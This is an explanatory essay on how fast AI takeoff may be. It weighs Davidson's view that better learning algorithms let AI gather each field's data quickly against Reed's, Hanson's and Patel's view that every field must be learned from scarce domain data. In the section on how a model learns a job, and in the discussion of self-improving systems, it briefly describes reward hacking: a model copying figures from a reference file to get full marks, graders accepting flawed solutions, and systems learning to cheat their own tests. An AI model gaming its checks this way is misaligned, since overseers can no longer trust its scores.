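# Fast or slow AI takeoff: how long it takes to get data from every field into AI models

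## What the two sides disagree about

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from useful but limited to far more capable, or far more consequential, than people. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last. Much of the disagreement is about how long AI systems will take to go from being able to do AI research to being able to do most other work, and whether the time needed to gather training data determines this.

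On the rapid view, automated AI research soon produces systems that need very little data to learn a new field, so takeoff lasts months or a few years. Tom Davidson, a research fellow at Forethought, defends this view in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). On the gradual view, AI has to learn each field, such as law, chip-making or nursing, from domain data, meaning records of that field's work. Much of this data is scarce or private, and nobody has recorded some of it yet, so the time needed to collect it makes takeoff last many years. Tom Reed argues for a version of this view in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026).

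### What "slow" and "fast" refer to

Writers have used "slow" for very different spans of time. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom counted decades or centuries as slow and minutes to days as fast. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both end points hard to define and proposes measuring progress in physical technology once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics then make in each calendar year. On the fast view as she describes it, AI improves itself within months and then needs only months, weeks or days for inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view she describes, the world still becomes unrecognisable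 within years.

The news outlet Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, gives the slower side's range as perhaps five years, 20 years or longer. Below, "rapid" means months or a few years and "gradual" means many years, so Cotra's "slow" takeoff may well count as rapid. She also describes sceptics who belong to neither side of the dispute about data. They expect no takeoff, because they think AI will speed research up only modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

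A second ambiguity is what is growing. Davidson's 2023 framework for estimating takeoff speeds separates capability takeoff (how fast AI's abilities grow) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). It measures capability takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A system counts as soon as it could do an accountant's work, even if no firm has bought it. Regulation, resistance from workers and caution can hold back impact while abilities keep growing. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, presents a Takeoff Tracker that follows direct measures of economic impact, so the tracker might barely move during a steep capability takeoff.

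### How a model learns a job

An AI model is a neural network, a web of connected units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the model's outputs. Developers do this in stages, and the job of building a financial forecast shows what each stage contributes. The forecast is a spreadsheet that projects a company's revenue, costs and cash from stated assumptions.

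In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI. The data includes textbooks on valuation, forum answers about formulas and some finished workbooks. The resulting base model can explain how analysts discount future cash, and it can produce a page that resembles a forecast. But few of those documents show how an analyst worked, such as which sheet she built first or what she did when the balance sheet failed to balance. Reed thinks the same is true of most occupations, where the available text is description, commentary or advice about the work. He makes an exception for programming, because the text of a program is the work itself.

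Developers can fill the gap with expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a skilled person doing a task. An analyst builds the workbook while software records each step. The developers then use supervised fine-tuning, further training that teaches the model to reproduce those steps. Davidson notes in the Forethought essay that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers for demonstrations of this job. A recording also captures some tacit knowledge, the know-how people use but haven't written down, but it misses whatever the analyst decided in her head or over the phone.

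Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It practises in an RL environment, a simulated workplace or set of tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe a copy of Excel in which the model must turn raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region. A scoring program, called a grader, compares the result with a reference solution. A laboratory could train the model on the forecast in the same way, by giving it a set of accounts and checking its projections against an expert's. If the grader checks only the totals, a model that finds the reference file can copy the figures and get full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently said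 that resistance to it was the most important quality of a good environment.

RL also needs a model with some initial ability, because common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, concludes that a model must already have some chance of finding the right solution, which is why laboratories need so many expert trajectories in every field. He describes RL itself as a way of making synthetic data (training data produced by an AI system or a simulation). The laboratory uses computing power to generate attempts, keeps those that pass and trains the model on them. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source recipe for training AI agents, likewise fine-tunes the agent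 on trajectories from a stronger "teacher" model before using RL to teach it to recover from errors and explore other routes.

Models can practice on this scale only in situations that developers can replay. Developers can start a thousand copies of a model from the same accounts and the same blank spreadsheet, but they cannot replay a takeover bid that relied on the resulting forecast. Patel points out in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that the copies also cannot all build the same real company or fight the same election.

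Recent recipes blur the boundaries between these stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) inserts a "midtraining" stage after pre-training, with 39.4 billion tokens (fragments of words) of records of AI agents using tools. *No Second Run* (2026) puts such records into pre-training itself. Small and medium-sized open models attempted tasks through nine different software set-ups, which produced about two million records without human demonstrators. After checks, 1.1 million remained, or more than 100 billion tokens. But the *Priming* mixture was deliberately weighted towards software engineering, and the tasks in *No Second Run* came with tests that a computer could run. Neither collection shows that a laboratory could produce good records of financial forecasting, let alone nursing, in the same way.

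Some developers also divide post-training by field. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a 2026 pattern in which developers train a specialist model for each domain, using fine-tuning and then RL, and use these specialists as teachers for one general model. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten such teachers. One reason for this approach is that mixing mathematics, code and tool use in a single RL run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the leading laboratories depend on it, because most of them disclose little about their methods.

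Finally, the model is deployed, for example at a bank. It can read the bank's templates and house rules during a session and follow them. This is in-context learning, and it takes few examples. But the model's weights don't change, so it ordinarily doesn't retain what it learned after the session ends. Patel considers this a waste, because only deployment reveals how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model makes there.

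### The trained model and the learning algorithm

Much of the rapid view depends on distinguishing a trained model from the learning algorithm that produced it, because they differ in how well they carry over to new work. A trained model is a particular set of weights, and the learning algorithm is the procedure that turned data into those weights. Trained models often have poor transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task does little to improve performance on another. For example, a network that has learned chess plays Go badly. But Davidson points out in the Forethought essay that the learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both games by training a network on each.

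Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose, for illustration, that today's algorithm needs 10,000 recordings of analysts building forecasts and a future one needs 50. Before training, the future algorithm contains no more information about finance than today's does, so the laboratory still has to obtain the 50 recordings, but a handful of analysts could make them in a few weeks. Davidson expects AI systems doing research inside a data centre to find such an algorithm. Reed answers that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency doesn't help where no relevant data exists.

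### Three shortages and three phases

"Not enough data" can mean several things. Forethought's essay separates these meanings using a scheme that Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. Reed names Bradley as an earlier proponent of the gradual view.

- **Data quantity** is more data of a kind the developer already holds, such as further recordings of analysts building similar forecasts.
- **Data quality** is data that shows the same skills at a higher level. The developer might record better analysts or filter out the careless ones.
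- **Data coverage** is data on skills absent from the existing set. Davidson's example is the spreadsheet job itself. A developer with any number of finished workbooks, and no record of how anyone made one, lacks coverage, and more finished workbooks will not supply it.

He also divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers scale up present methods until AI automates AI research. He says this phase ends when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI from after 2020. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, with little growth in computing hardware. The third is broad deployment, in which AI becomes expert in thousands of fields by learning from each field's data.

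| Phase | Forethought: rapid view | Reed: gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Data may cause a significant delay, especially if RL transfers poorly and each research skill needs its own data | Research consists of many skills that each take real-world experience, as Reed told Transformer |
| Software intelligence explosion | Some slowing, though Davidson would be surprised if it more than doubled the length | AI improves on internal tests without becoming superintelligent in other fields |
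| Broad deployment | Short: in competitive industries, AI learns to automate most work within about a year | The main delay: much of the necessary data comes into being only as AI goes to work in each field |

Davidson and Reed are closest on the first phase. Davidson grants that limited data already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that good research judgement is poorly documented. He expects data to slow progress in the second phase too, partly because AI will have to produce better data than any expert can provide, and partly because there will be no body of human writing about its newest inventions for it to learn from. In his essay, Reed mostly takes automated AI research as given and considers what would follow, so the two disagree most about broad deployment.

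The two sides therefore disagree about whether capability takeoff has to wait for deployment. Davidson thinks that, inside a data centre, AI can gain the ability to learn almost any job, and that wide economic effects come once companies supply the data and adopt the result. Reed treats adoption as one of the ways AI gains abilities. If a system can learn to run a supply chain only by working in one, firms that hesitate to adopt AI also hold back what it can do, and capability takeoff cannot outpace deployment.

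### What both sides accept

Both sides think AI will become extremely capable. Reed says superintelligence is possible, and he thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal 50 years from now. Transformer describes the dispute as far more about when AI will become that capable than whether it will.

Both sides also think today's methods will not be enough. Davidson calls current algorithms very data-hungry and looks to better training procedures, stronger in-context learning, synthetic data or an entirely new approach. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that making current models larger cannot make them as sample-efficient as humans. They disagree about how soon the new methods will come. Davidson expects automated researchers to find them through a massive parallel search, while Reed told Transformer that automated researchers will probably be weaker specifically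 at inventing new paradigms.

Some experiments take a long time no matter who designs them. Transformer gives the example of an anti-ageing medicine, whose effect might take 60 years to establish. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects very fast progress but accepts that there will be delays of this kind. Such a trial is also an extreme case of missing data, because its results do not exist until the patients have grown old. The two sides disagree about how much ordinary work resembles that trial and how much resembles spreadsheet work, for which a few recordings and a good learning algorithm might be enough.

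## The case that every field must be learned from its own data

The gradual view is older than today's language models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 and an in-person debate from 2011 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson answered that ability comes mainly from a vast stock of specific knowledge, and that a few new insights into how minds work would add little. If Hanson is right, an AI that redesigns itself still has nearly all of that knowledge left to learn.

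### Hanson's argument from content

Hanson summarized the 2011 debate in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says the dispute depends on how powerful the undiscovered insights into the "architecture" of thinking are, meaning the general design of a mind as distinct from what it knows about particular topics. In the scenario he doubted, a research team finds a powerful insight of this kind and builds an AI around it, and the AI uses its advantage to find the next one. Eventually it learns so well that it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within a few weeks. Davidson also argues that a better way of learning comes first and knowledge of each field follows, though he allows months rather than weeks.

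Hanson based his doubt mainly on the economics of innovation, where most of the value comes from many small improvements. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky blamed Engelbart's failure on weak feedback. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor's own resources or structure, and he thought human brains had succeeded at this while Engelbart had not.

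A reader of Hanson's 2011 post objected that an AI better at research than any human might produce ten or a hundred times as many small insights each week, so progress could be fast even if it consists of small insights. This objection has become more pressing since. The gradual view therefore also needs the claim that an AI cannot get the necessary content by thinking, and Hanson based that claim on the experience of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat.

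Lenat built Eurisko, a program that tried to improve its own methods. Yudkowsky admired its design, but Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He therefore started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, in a formal language, until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc was close to being able to support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for the next ten years. Hanson defended the project on Overcoming Bias in 2008 and thought its reasoning plausible. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast. He wrote that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

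Large language models have since borne out the part of Hanson's claim about content, because they became capable by absorbing an enormous amount of it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel credits most of the progress of the last few years to more and better data. He points out that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He infers from this small gap that data matters more than training tricks, because competitors can copy data far more easily, from a model's public outputs. This evidence is indirect, because research ideas also spread through papers and staff who change employers.

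The other part of the claim, that general insights matter little, has proved much less accurate. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. One commenter on his 2008 post asked whether an AI might skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what happened. A few general insights, including the Transformer network design and the simple training task of predicting the next word, were enough to extract knowledge of thousands of subjects from text that nobody had prepared for the purpose.

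That success applies to knowledge that people have written down. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones argues that the success gave a misleading picture of how AI will advance. Models trained on one huge collection of text became fairly good at many things at once because the text already covered many fields. But much of what a plumber, lawyer or negotiator knows is tacit, and practice in one job may not help with another. He asks whether an AI that had learned to be a town planner in Leeds would know how to be one in Bristol. He expects a "slow grind" in which AI masters one field after another, even if its general reasoning is superhuman.

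Hugh-Jones bases this claim on people, who take years to specialise and don't easily carry their skills into a new profession. In one respect the comparison overstates how much training AI needs, because every new planner must be trained, while a company can train one model and run as many copies as it likes.

### Reed's argument

Reed, who according to Lawfare co-hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest recent statement of the gradual view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He warns readers that his claims are bombastic and often flippant, but the argument underneath has a clear structure. Reed lists five claims, the last of which follows from the others:

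1. An AI cannot become good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need in order to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot fix this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fix it either.
5. The data will therefore become available only as AI goes to work throughout the economy.

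The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would score higher on the laboratory's tests and appear to approach superintelligence, but its real ability outside AI research would hardly change.

He cites the unevenness of AI's abilities as evidence that skill needs practice. He notes that models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but aren't close to practising law and still lose consistently at tic-tac-toe. He thinks this unevenness mostly reflects the training data, and he sees no reason for it to end when AI automates AI research. As an example of how developers now add abilities, he cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and describes each one as a week's work by a single engineer to fix a single failure in a leading model.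 If developers add abilities one fix at a time, progress in AI research won't bring other abilities with it.

Specific failures are weak evidence because they are soon out of date. Hugh-Jones, who argues from such failures himself, admits that whenever someone named a task AI couldn't do, the next version could do it. This fits both views, since developers may have fixed each failure separately or one broad improvement may have fixed many at once. Reed concedes that RL may generalise better than he thinks, but says the companies would have demonstrated it by now if it did. He is unconvinced by Amodei's comparison of RL with the early days of pre-training, when models began to pick up general abilities from broad text. Reed acknowledges that Mechanize seems to share Amodei's expectation that RL will generalise, so the company behind one of his best examples draws the opposite conclusion from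 its own work.

### Text about a task and records of a task

AI companies already have an enormous amount of text, but Reed complains that most of it describes tasks and very little records people doing them. For example, the internet has plenty of advice on raising venture capital but few records of what founders told investors, how the investors answered, and which offers the founders turned down. A model trained on this text learns to give fundraising advice but has few examples of fundraising to learn from.

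Reed uses Dominion, a card game with many strategy guides online, as his test. He finds that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes persuasively about the game but isn't great at it. Its training rewarded advice that looked good, whether or not it won games. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess.

Programming is the exception because its text is the work itself, rather than a description of the work like a president's biography. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has written that line. Public code collections such as GitHub hold millions of examples of this work, which Reed gives as one reason AI has advanced faster in coding than elsewhere. Even here he sees a gap between the text and the job, since companies cannot yet simply hire a coding agent in place of a software engineer.

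He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing coding data. He thinks most other kinds of work lack a comparable source of data today.

Like code, contracts, court filings and mathematical proofs are text that people produce as part of their work, and a model that writes a sound contract has done some of a lawyer's job. But these documents leave out the process behind them, such as the negotiation that led to a clause or the proofs that failed. The shortage of data therefore varies within a profession. In law, it is mild for drafting and severe for deciding what a client should accept.

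### Why practice needs expert examples first

For most work, Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a model needs expert examples before it can learn by trial and error, because RL has nothing to strengthen until some attempts succeed. Chess was an exception, since AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, without records of human games.

A model's chance of completing a task falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the model has a 50% chance at each one. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If developers run 64 attempts, the chance that even one succeeds is about 1 in 16,000, so RL almost always has no success to reinforce. Now suppose the developers first train the model on expert examples, which raise its chance at each step to 90%. It then completes the task in about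 12% of attempts, and a batch of 64 should contain seven or eight successes. From that point, RL can improve the model without more examples.

AlphaZero avoided this problem because it learned chess by playing itself, and some games end in a win even when both sides play very badly. It therefore had some wins to learn from straight away, whereas a model that is a beginner at drafting securities filings may never produce an acceptable one.

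Patel recommends reading the job advertisements of Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts to produce training data, to see how specialised the expert examples are. The companies seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to draft market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write model answers, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring rules.

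Developers can reduce this need by giving credit for partial success or by starting the model on easier versions of the task, although somebody must understand the work well enough to divide it up. The examples can also come from a stronger model, as they did in *Orchard*, provided the stronger model has already learned the skill. A model that begins with more general ability will succeed more often on its first attempts, so the number of examples a field requires could fall as models improve. Patel's mechanism shows that a model needs some initial ability in each field, but how many examples it needs to get there depends on how much it already knows.

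He doesn't claim that the need for examples prevents automation. Many office tasks are so common that a laboratory can afford to train for them very inefficiently and spread the cost over billions of uses. Jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day are harder, and he counts software engineering among them. For those jobs, he says, the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. He left whether such researchers could succeed for a later post.

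Patel (2025) also treats the laboratories' spending as a clue to their expectations. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was puzzled that some people expect very capable AI soon and are also enthusiastic about the current expansion of RL. He argued that if a system that learns like a human were close, training models on tasks with checkable outcomes would be a doomed approach. Reed takes the same spending as a sign that the companies expect models to keep generalising poorly. But a company could sensibly train models for today's customers and use the revenue to look for a better way to learn, so its spending is weak evidence of how close it thinks the better method is.

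### When better sample efficiency doesn't help

Reed has two answers to people who expect more efficient learning to solve the problem. One, for which he cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, is that most efficiency gains so far seem to come from better data and few from better algorithms. Optimists cite the gains of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with a fraction of the computing power. If such gains came mostly from better data, they are poor evidence that AI researchers working only on algorithms could produce a large jump in sample efficiency.

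He puts more weight on the other answer, that efficiency multiplies the value of data and so doesn't help when there is no data. If a skill takes a million examples to learn today, a thousandfold improvement cuts that to a thousand, which greatly helps a laboratory that has a thousand examples but doesn't help one that has none.

The arithmetic is correct, but it matters why the laboratory has no data. *A Stargate for Data* agrees with Reed that most know-how has never reached the internet and lives inside organisations or in people's heads, but adds that laboratories can license private datasets or pay experts to create new ones. Reed himself says the data is missing "at least" in a form that companies can readily use, which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't exist. Where people already do a job every day, somebody could record them, and efficient learning would reduce the number of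 recordings needed. Reed's argument about zero data applies fully only to work whose results nobody can yet observe, such as selling a product that doesn't exist.

Reed considers this possibility in a footnote. He suggests that Anthropic could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job, but he thinks AI progress would still have to wait for the company's slow and expensive involvement in the real economy. That may be so, but recording workers is different from deploying AI, and it can begin before the AI is any good at the job. Reed needs his arguments against simulation to show that AI itself must be deployed.

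### How an isolated system would know it was improving

Reed's first argument against simulation is that an AI cannot write a reliable test for a profession it doesn't yet understand. An AI in a data centre could invent practice tasks for any profession, but it would need a way to tell good performance from bad. If it trains against an unreliable test, it will learn to pass the test rather than do the work well.

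Reed illustrates this with SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automatic scoring. The projects' human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted. So even in coding, the field with the best data and the easiest checks, developers could raise their models' scores without producing more code that a maintainer would use. Reed asks how an AI could tell from a written test whether its successor had become better at winning the US presidency. He also mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that the only informative test of whether an AI can run a restaurant would be to open one.

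Evidence from systems that already improve themselves supports part of this. According to the article *Recursive Self-Improvement*, current systems work best when an external evaluator stays fixed, so the AI can edit its instructions and tools but not the definition of success. There is little public evidence of systems that also improve their own tests without learning to cheat them.

But a fixed external test can be a program as well as a customer or a voter. A system can't control a proof checker, or a program that measures whether other code runs faster. Reed's argument is persuasive for work that only experienced people or the passage of time can judge, but much weaker for work that a machine can check. AI may let machines check more kinds of work by writing better checks. A flawed test can still be useful. If half of the solutions it accepts are good, training on them may teach the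 model something, though Reed is right that the score will exaggerate how much.

### Preferences that don't exist until people act

Reed calls his other argument against simulation more fundamental and more speculative. It comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge that markets use, because it is scattered among millions of people. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier, in his work on socialist planning, and says he isn't sure he understands it well.

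Applied to AI, the argument is that whether a new product is good depends on whether people choose it over the alternatives at a given price, and they may not form those preferences until they face the decision. A company creates this information by launching the product. Before then, an AI in a data centre cannot find the information in any archive or calculate it, however intelligent it is, because the facts it would need do not exist yet.

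Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy from online guides, and the other players make his plan worthless within about five minutes. He expects a superintelligence that has spent a year improving itself in isolation to do about as badly when it first enters the real economy.

Reed identifies something that no amount of computing can replace, but this argument applies to fewer tasks than his other claims. He applies it to "several tasks", whereas he says that practice data is missing for most. It fits launching a product, fighting an election or negotiating a treaty, where success depends on how other people respond, but it matters little for reconciling accounts or checking a building plan against regulations. Human newcomers also lack this information. An entrepreneur who enters a market has to discover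 what customers want, and a good one does so faster than a bad one. So the argument shows that an AI would have to take part in the market to learn about it, but not how long that would take.

### Why AI laboratories depend on the outside world

Reed concludes from these claims that AI companies will have to send their models out to work and persuade customers to share the resulting data. Bradley had made an earlier version of this case on Twitter. Reed quotes him as saying that we should not "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world". A lab depends on others for both its data and the problems it works on. Hanson makes a similar point about Engelbart, whose small team had the right ideas but lacked the many users who later turned those ideas into effective tools.

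In his footnote on factories, Reed credits Bradley with another argument against collecting all the data in advance. The mix of tasks in an economy may change as firms adopt AI. For instance, if an AI takes over the routine part of an insurance clerk's day, the clerk spends more time on disputed claims, and recordings from before the change contain too few of them. The laboratory can only find out what the next task to automate looks like once its previous system is in use. This is a reason to proceed in stages even if every company were willing to share its records, though it doesn't establish how long each stage would last.

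AI companies could shorten the process by becoming the employers. Reed thinks they may do best to enter industries one at a time and run whole businesses, because they could then collect data without persuading anyone else to adopt their systems. They would still have to wait for those businesses to find customers.

### What changes if models can learn on the job

Reed's argument assumes that a model learns mainly before its release. If a released model could learn from its work and keep what it learned, it would still need practice to become skilled, but it would get that practice on the job. AI companies would still lack data on most tasks, but they wouldn't need it in advance, and they wouldn't have to simulate a market that their model could enter. Deployment would remain necessary but might no longer be slow, because thousands of copies could each start learning a different occupation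 in the same week.

Today's models do some of this within a single session. Patel describes writing an essay with a model whose first suggestions are bad. After he has rewritten several paragraphs, it begins to pick up his style, but it loses this when the session ends. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the example in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls this a "Skill Issue" because Patel has done little of the work that better tools and preparation would allow. That seems a fair answer for an essayist's style, but it is harder to see how a set of notes could replace the judgement someone builds up over years in a job.

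Reed grants that automated researchers might try to develop such a learner inside the data centre, but he doubts that they could. To find out which of two learning algorithms is better, they would have to test both on a varied set of real problems, as evolution did with human learning, and an isolated laboratory has no such set.

This reply is weaker than the rest of his case. Choosing between learning algorithms takes far less than data from every field; a varied sample of problems is enough. A laboratory can already test them on coding, mathematics, games, office software and its own research. Laboratories also aren't isolated in practice, since they sell access to their models and can see many of the problems that customers bring. Davidson makes a similar point in the Forethought essay, where he expects AI companies to check new learning methods against some real-world tasks as they go.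 Davidson's essay doesn't name Reed in its main text, but it is the most direct response to this line of argument. Reed later recorded a narration of his own essay with the argument essentially unchanged, but he did so two weeks before Davidson's essay appeared on 8 September 2026, so the narration contains no answer to it.

Reed's argument is stronger when he says that experience of the world comes in "serial time". Even a perfect learner can't find out whether a funding round succeeded until it closes, or whether an election strategy worked until after the vote. He says a sealed-off AI could not cure Alzheimer's disease, run a Fortune 500 company or design a better military drone, and most of these tasks have similarly slow feedback. They are good examples against the claim he sets out to rebut, that an AI superhuman in every field will arrive rapidly. But Davidson's claim about broad deployment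 is that AI could soon learn to automate most work, and most work gives feedback within hours or days and already has many people doing it. An AI that learned quickly on the job could take over much of that work years before it mastered the tasks on Reed's list.

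## The case that a better learning algorithm makes the data quick to gather

Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful AI would need a great deal of knowledge, but thought a better-designed mind could acquire it far faster than people had. Davidson's September 2026 essay describes a more specific version of this idea, in which automated researchers find the better way of learning.

### Yudkowsky's argument from design

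In his 2011 debate with Hanson, reprinted in their book, Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain. Natural selection had accumulated useful content in genes over millions of years. Then a new kind of mind appeared that could produce in hours what would have taken evolution millions of years. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, so he inferred that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Hanson agreed that something important had changed, but thought it was the ability to pass on culture, which let people keep knowledge that used to die with its owner. He doubted that many more gains of that size were left to find. Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough.

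Yudkowsky also argued that an AI could learn quickly because computer hardware is much faster than the brain. A laptop's processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, while he estimated the brain's rate at about 200. A machine that did the brain's work a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. A year-long experiment would still take a year, but the machine could study existing findings much faster. The AI he imagined gets most of its knowledge from the internet, because it can understand what people have stored there.

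Much of the debate was about whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson called this the key question, and he granted that the whole economy might grow much faster as machines took over more of its work. Yudkowsky tried to separate this from the question of whether any design, whoever built it, could "learn and absorb existing content very quickly". The second question matters more for the length of takeoff. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in the same book, Yudkowsky held that to win the argument, Hanson had to show both that content matters and that there are no "master tricks" for learning it faster. Yudkowsky thought the scientific method had been one such trick. Hanson pointed again to the small gains that make up most innovation.

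### What AlphaGo Zero added

Six years later, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a new program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, as evidence for his side. The previous AlphaGo used one network to predict good moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero did both with a single network and learned nothing from human games. It played against itself and used the results to improve its estimates of which moves would win. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo.

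Yudkowsky emphasised that the program did not use the opening patterns and tactics that people had developed over centuries and taught to children from an early age. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind should have prevented rapid gains, yet the program played better without it. Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than professionals in about two years, without any AI improving itself.

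Go has exact rules, so a program can practise as much as it likes and always find out who won. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself, and replied that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn less than the program learned in three days. A sceptic who argues that the real world is messier must therefore assume that it holds many facts that even an extremely fast mind would learn slowly, and that an AI could not quickly absorb those facts from people, although people absorb them from each other.

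This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human expertise is a barrier in itself, but it is weak evidence about fields where practice is slow or hard to repeat. AlphaGo Zero was not sample-efficient. It played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, which was possible because each game took very little time and computing. A trainee lawyer cannot practice on a million merger negotiations. Hanson raised a different objection, pointing out that computing already had simple general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that far outperform people at particular tasks. He thought one more such tool was little evidence that a few of them could do work as varied as a whole economy's.

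Another difference, according to a reader who later discussed Yudkowsky's essay online, is that Go was not a competitive industry, and each advance should be smaller where many companies compete. The same reader thought a large jump might still happen if all the companies pursued a shallow kind of AI that sells well and neglected a deeper kind that earns little until it is finished.

### Davidson's argument in three steps

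Davidson does not assume that AI can practise every job for free. In the Forethought essay, his argument has three steps:

1. AI automates AI research, a field where the laboratory has data and feedback at hand.
2. The automated researchers find a way of learning that is at least as sample-efficient as a person's.
3. An AI that learns this way needs only about as much data for each job as a person needs, and it can use messy data, as people do.

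The first step relies on AI companies doing AI research themselves, which gives them access to the work that they don't have to a law firm's. If an AI is bad at designing experiments, the company can watch its experiments fail and study why. The company's AI systems can then spend a long time writing better demonstrations, scoring rules and practice environments, and human researchers can help until fairly late in the software intelligence explosion.

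Davidson doesn't expect the explosion to need growing amounts of data either. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate past progress in software, that is, in getting the same ability from less computing power and data. Researchers need to run more and more experiments, but they can use the same data in each one.

He expects the early acceleration to be moderate. He supposes that once AI matches human researchers, the two together might supply ten times as much intellectual labour as before. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2), and AI as a whole about twice as fast. He calls these numbers very rough in a footnote to the Forethought essay.

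Davidson claims only that a shortage of data will not stop the explosion, and he accepts that a shortage of computing power might. Some improvements to algorithms work better when models are trained with more computing power and more data. If software would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, he says, this could "very plausibly block" an explosion. He counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than of data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the compute objection separately and describes it as one of the strongest.

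For the last step, Davidson estimates that people could record enough work in a few months if they all cooperated. Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. Both claims can be true, because Davidson is describing what a much better learner could do with the recordings, but his third step therefore depends on the second.

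### Four routes to an efficient learner

The second step requires a large improvement. Davidson says today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. He thinks AI will probably match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of the explosion, and he describes four ways this could happen.

**Training from scratch.** Researchers could find a way to turn a new network into a skilled one with much less data. Human learning shows that such a procedure is possible, and Davidson sees many ways in which AI training could be even more efficient. But he is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far, or whether this route will reach the human level.

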